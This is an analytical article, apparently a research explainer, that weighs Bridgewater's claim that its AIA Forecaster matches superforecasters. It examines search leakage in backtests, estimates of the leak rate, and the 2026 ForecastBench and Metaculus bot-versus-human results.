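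Even without seeing the market price, the system beat the market here, scoring 0.085 to the market's 0.096 (lower is better), but the price may have been out of date. The survey showed prices from July 12, nine days before forecasts were due. If Bridgewater used those prices, its system could read nine days of news that they didn't reflect. Across 3,175 ForecastBench questions, Dominus found that the older prices scored 0.084 and the prices on the due date scored 0.077. A 0.007 difference would account for much of the system's 0.011 advantage.

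Many of the 76 questions also had no outcome yet. Some have deadlines as late as 2050, and Dominus counted only 57 market questions from the survey that had resolved by August 2026, so at least 19 of the 76 were still open then. ForecastBench scores an open question by the distance between the forecast and the platform's latest crowd estimate, which tends to reward both the system and people for staying close to the crowd.

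### Live markets in August 2025

Alur and colleagues also ran a live test on questions that had no outcome yet, so the system could not have seen the answers. Each night from August 15 to 21, 2025, they drew 250 questions at random from about 1,500 open markets and withheld the market prices from the system. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed. On these, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111.

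The system beat the market here but trailed it on MarketLiquid, and Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to tell which is more accurate. All 64 also closed within eleven days of the forecast, so the result doesn't show how well the system forecasts several months ahead. The benefit of search is much clearer, since without it the system scored 0.3609.

For the 1,750 cases in which the market was still open, Alur and colleagues could measure only how close the forecasts were to the market price. The mean squared difference was 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without, which correspond to typical gaps of about 23 and 30 percentage points. On this measure, a forecaster who knew every outcome in advance would score much worse than a program that copied the price. Search brought the forecasts closer to the market price, which probably made them more accurate, but these cases can't show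 whether the system or the market was right when they disagreed.

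## Does the claim of parity hold up?

Every comparison between the AIA Forecaster and superforecasters is a backtest. The superforecasters answered the questions in July 2024, and the system answered them in 2025, when many of the outcomes were already on the web. If a search returns one of those outcomes, the system can look skilful without forecasting anything. Alur and colleagues call this error foreknowledge bias. The training data for o3 end before the questions begin, so the main risk comes from the searches.

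### How later news gets past a date filter

A search provider can leave out pages published after a given date, but a page published earlier may have changed since then. Some pages show live prices, and others, such as Wikipedia articles, are constantly revised. The provider usually reads the current version.

Alur and colleagues asked Search-A about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of July 21, 2024. The response included a price of about $108.72 for July 23, 2025, taken from a live display on the website TipRanks. With the same cutoff, a search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi returned news that his rating had passed 2800 in December 2024.

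Alur and colleagues blocked some of the pages that leaked most often, including share-price histories, weather records for French towns and Wikipedia articles on chess players. ForecastBench's data-series questions, which make up 422 of the 498 questions, cover these kinds of subjects.

### How much did the leaks matter?

To find the remaining leaks, Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag signs of later knowledge in the search results and the forecaster's reasoning. They then checked 502 of its classifications by hand. They found leaks in 16 of the 81 responses it had flagged and in 9 of the 421 it had not. The model therefore caught 16 of 25 leaks, or 64%.

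In a larger set of 4,411 responses, the detector flagged 236. Alur and colleagues estimate that 47 of these were real leaks and that the detector missed another 26, so that 1.65% of all responses contained leaks.

The true leak rate is probably higher. The estimate assumes that the detector catches 64% of leaks, but that figure comes from a hand-checked sample in which 16% of responses were flagged, compared with 5% in the larger set. The extra flagged responses make the detector look better at catching leaks than it is. A safer method is to take the share of unflagged responses in the sample that contained leaks, 9 in 421, and apply it to the 4,175 responses that the detector passed. That gives about 89 missed leaks and a total of 136, or 3.1%. Because this estimate is based on only nine missed leaks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 5%.

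Even a low leak rate can affect many questions, because ten agents each run their own searches. If each question drew 30 responses and leaks fell at random, a 1.65% rate would affect about 39% of questions (1 − (1 − 0.0165)³⁰). But leaks cluster on certain topics, which lowers that share, and many reveal little. For example, Tapestry's price in July 2025 hardly helps with a question about August 2024. Alur and colleagues do not report how many of o3's questions the leaks affected.

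Alur and colleagues also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.1076 on MarketLiquid, beating the market price (0.1106) and every other model they tried. But they call its performance "a mirage" because 17% of its news queries had leaked, and those leaks affected 57% of the questions.

They publish no such check for o3 on MarketLiquid. Leaks could explain their finding that a mix of the system and the market beat the market alone by about 0.0046, since leaks would give the system information that traders did not have at the time.

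For ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues tested whether leaks had improved the score, using a version of the system without the supervisor or scaling, which scored 0.1159. Removing every flagged response raised the score to 0.1161. In what they call the worst case, they replaced the forecast with 50% on any question with at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166.

This is not really a worst case, because the rule leaves unchanged any question with one to four flags and any leak the detector missed. The change of 0.0007 adds up to about 0.35 Brier points over 498 questions. Replacing a confident, correct forecast with 50% raises that question's Brier score by up to 0.25, so the rule probably changed only a handful of questions.

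A small number of leaked answers would be enough to produce the system's lead over the superforecasters. The lead averages 0.0034 Brier points per question, or 1.7 points in total over 498 questions. If a forecast made without a leak scores about 0.11 on average and a copied answer scores zero, about 15 leaked answers would account for the whole lead. About 45 could hide a statistically significant lead for the superforecasters.

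The audit still gives some reason to think the effect was smaller than that. Removing the flagged responses changed the score by only 0.0002. If the missed leaks helped the system about as much as the flagged ones, all the leaks together would have improved the score by less than 0.001. The missed leaks may have been more useful, though, and a text-based detector cannot catch every kind of leak. For example, an old article about an obscure candidate may rank high in a search only because the candidate later won. Leaks probably did not create the near-tie with superforecasters, but they could explain part of the system's small lead.

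### An earlier claim that did not hold up

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made a similar claim for a system called FiveThirtyNine, reporting that it was more accurate than the crowd of forecasters on Metaculus.

| | FiveThirtyNine | AIA Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Metaculus crowd | Superforecasters |
| Questions | 177 | 498 |
| System before Platt scaling | 0.0999 | 0.1140 |
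| System after Platt scaling | 0.0934 | 0.1076 |
| Humans, not scaled | 0.0952 | 0.1110 |

Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster and helped create ForecastBench, tested FiveThirtyNine on a different set of questions and could not reproduce the result. Other critics noted that the system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts. They also suspected leaks of later information, because Google often has the wrong date for an article. Peter Mühlbacher, Lawrence Phillips and two co-authors criticize this and similar papers in a LessWrong post, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024).

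The AIA Forecaster also scores worse than the humans before scaling and better afterwards. But Bridgewater's case is stronger. Alur and colleagues compare the system with superforecasters instead of an open crowd. They cite the LessWrong post and scale the superforecasters' forecasts too, and the system still leads. They also measure the leaks and add a small live test.

That live test could rule out leaks, but it could not show parity with superforecasters because it included none. Halawi could run FiveThirtyNine on new questions, but outsiders can test only rebuilt versions of the AIA Forecaster. If a rebuilt version did worse, that would not settle whether the original works.

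### How forecasters received the report

In a May 2026 review of its own analyses and about 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks, Metaculus wrote that, among the papers claiming parity with superforecasters, the AIA Forecaster report "has done the best job here". But it did not consider the result conclusive, because the comparison with superforecasters was a backtest with known leaks and the live test covered only 64 markets. Metaculus was more willing to accept the report's findings on method, and cited them when recommending agentic search and Platt scaling to people who build bots.

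Metaculus also argued that claims of parity contradicted the live leaderboards. At the time, superforecasters still led ForecastBench, and the Metaculus Pros had beaten the bots in every contest. This argument is weaker now because the gap has closed or nearly closed on both leaderboards. But the newer results come from newer systems, so they do not show that Bridgewater was right about its own system in 2025.

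No other forecasting group appears to have publicly assessed the report's parity claim. Bridgewater also does not appear to have entered the system in a public live tournament. No bot named after AIA Labs finished in the top 20 of Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, though bot makers choose their own names and ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries. The 2026 debate about AI and superforecasters has been about other systems.

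### Parity on ForecastBench in 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi AI ranked highest, followed by xAI and Google DeepMind. One-sided tests comparing each system's accuracy with the superforecasters' gave p-values from 0.14 to 0.41, which, as with Bridgewater's result, showed no clear difference. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

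AI systems had already caught up with the superforecasters on data-series questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

These systems forecast events before they happen, so they cannot find the answers online. But they have not answered the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the institute adjusts each score for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. According to Dominus, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on the later questions it answered.

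Cassi's system beat the market by more in 2026 than the superforecasters did in 2024. The comparison is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat in both periods. Dominus checked one possible bias, the mix of close and lopsided questions, and found that it would change the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. Traders may still have become better or worse between the two periods.

In Bridgewater's comparison, the system answered the same questions as the superforecasters, but after many of the events had happened. Neither comparison had people and AI answer the same questions live.

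Eight days after the institute's July report, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that constantly improving AI systems were competing with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, which Hatch also wrote for Good Judgment, calls for a contest with the same questions, start time and information for both sides. Hatch says the company has an open invitation to the leading AI labs and that none has accepted.

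Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. This is only partly right. The superforecasters could confer for about half of the survey but, unlike Good Judgment's usual teams, could not revise their forecasts in the following months. Bridgewater's comparison uses the same survey, so it has the same limits.

Good Judgment suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for instance, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus tested 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. Copying cannot explain Cassi's result, because a system that only copied the market price would not beat the market.

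Luck might explain the result, though. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster points out that if enough AI systems take the test, one will pass by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both clearly beat the market at first, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, but neither did once Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters. Dominus defends the uncorrected figures for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

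Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market. It says superforecasters have consistently done better than the market on such decisions. The Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so this is a small and narrow test.

The institute planned a new superforecaster survey for autumn 2026. Good Judgment said in July that a survey like the last one would only "reset the clock", since the human forecasts would start going out of date again immediately.

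### Live contests between bots and people

Metaculus runs contests in which people and bots answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. Its seasonal Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won the Cup for the first time that summer, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September.

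Winning a contest of fifty questions takes luck as well as skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares the Cup results to exhibition matches, even though de Neufville works with Preseen and thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters. On August 20, before the summer Cup had ended, bots held five of the top ten places, which is better evidence of their general ability than one win.

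FutureEval, Metaculus's series for bots, is a stricter test. Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and compares it with a team of ten Pros. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it and see one another's forecasts, but the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Letting the Pros work together addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone, though the Pros are not superforecasters.

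If an event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), so a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
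| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the bots typically gave it about 41%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it more than 49%.

The Pros' lead in spring 2026 was not statistically significant either, but Metaculus warns against calling it a tie. Individual Pros were further ahead than the team score suggests: nine of the ten beat every bot. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer only four Pros beat every bot and that bots held four of the top ten places.

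The contest most relevant to Bridgewater's claim ran from April to June 2025, when o3 was new. A simple Metaculus bot that used o3 came second among 96 bots, but the ten best bots together lost clearly to the Pros. On ForecastBench, o3 on its own was much closer to the superforecasters than to the public, so parity on ForecastBench may have been easier to reach than parity with the Pros on live questions. The AIA Forecaster is more elaborate than Metaculus's bot and might have done better, but it did not enter the contest, so there is no way to tell.
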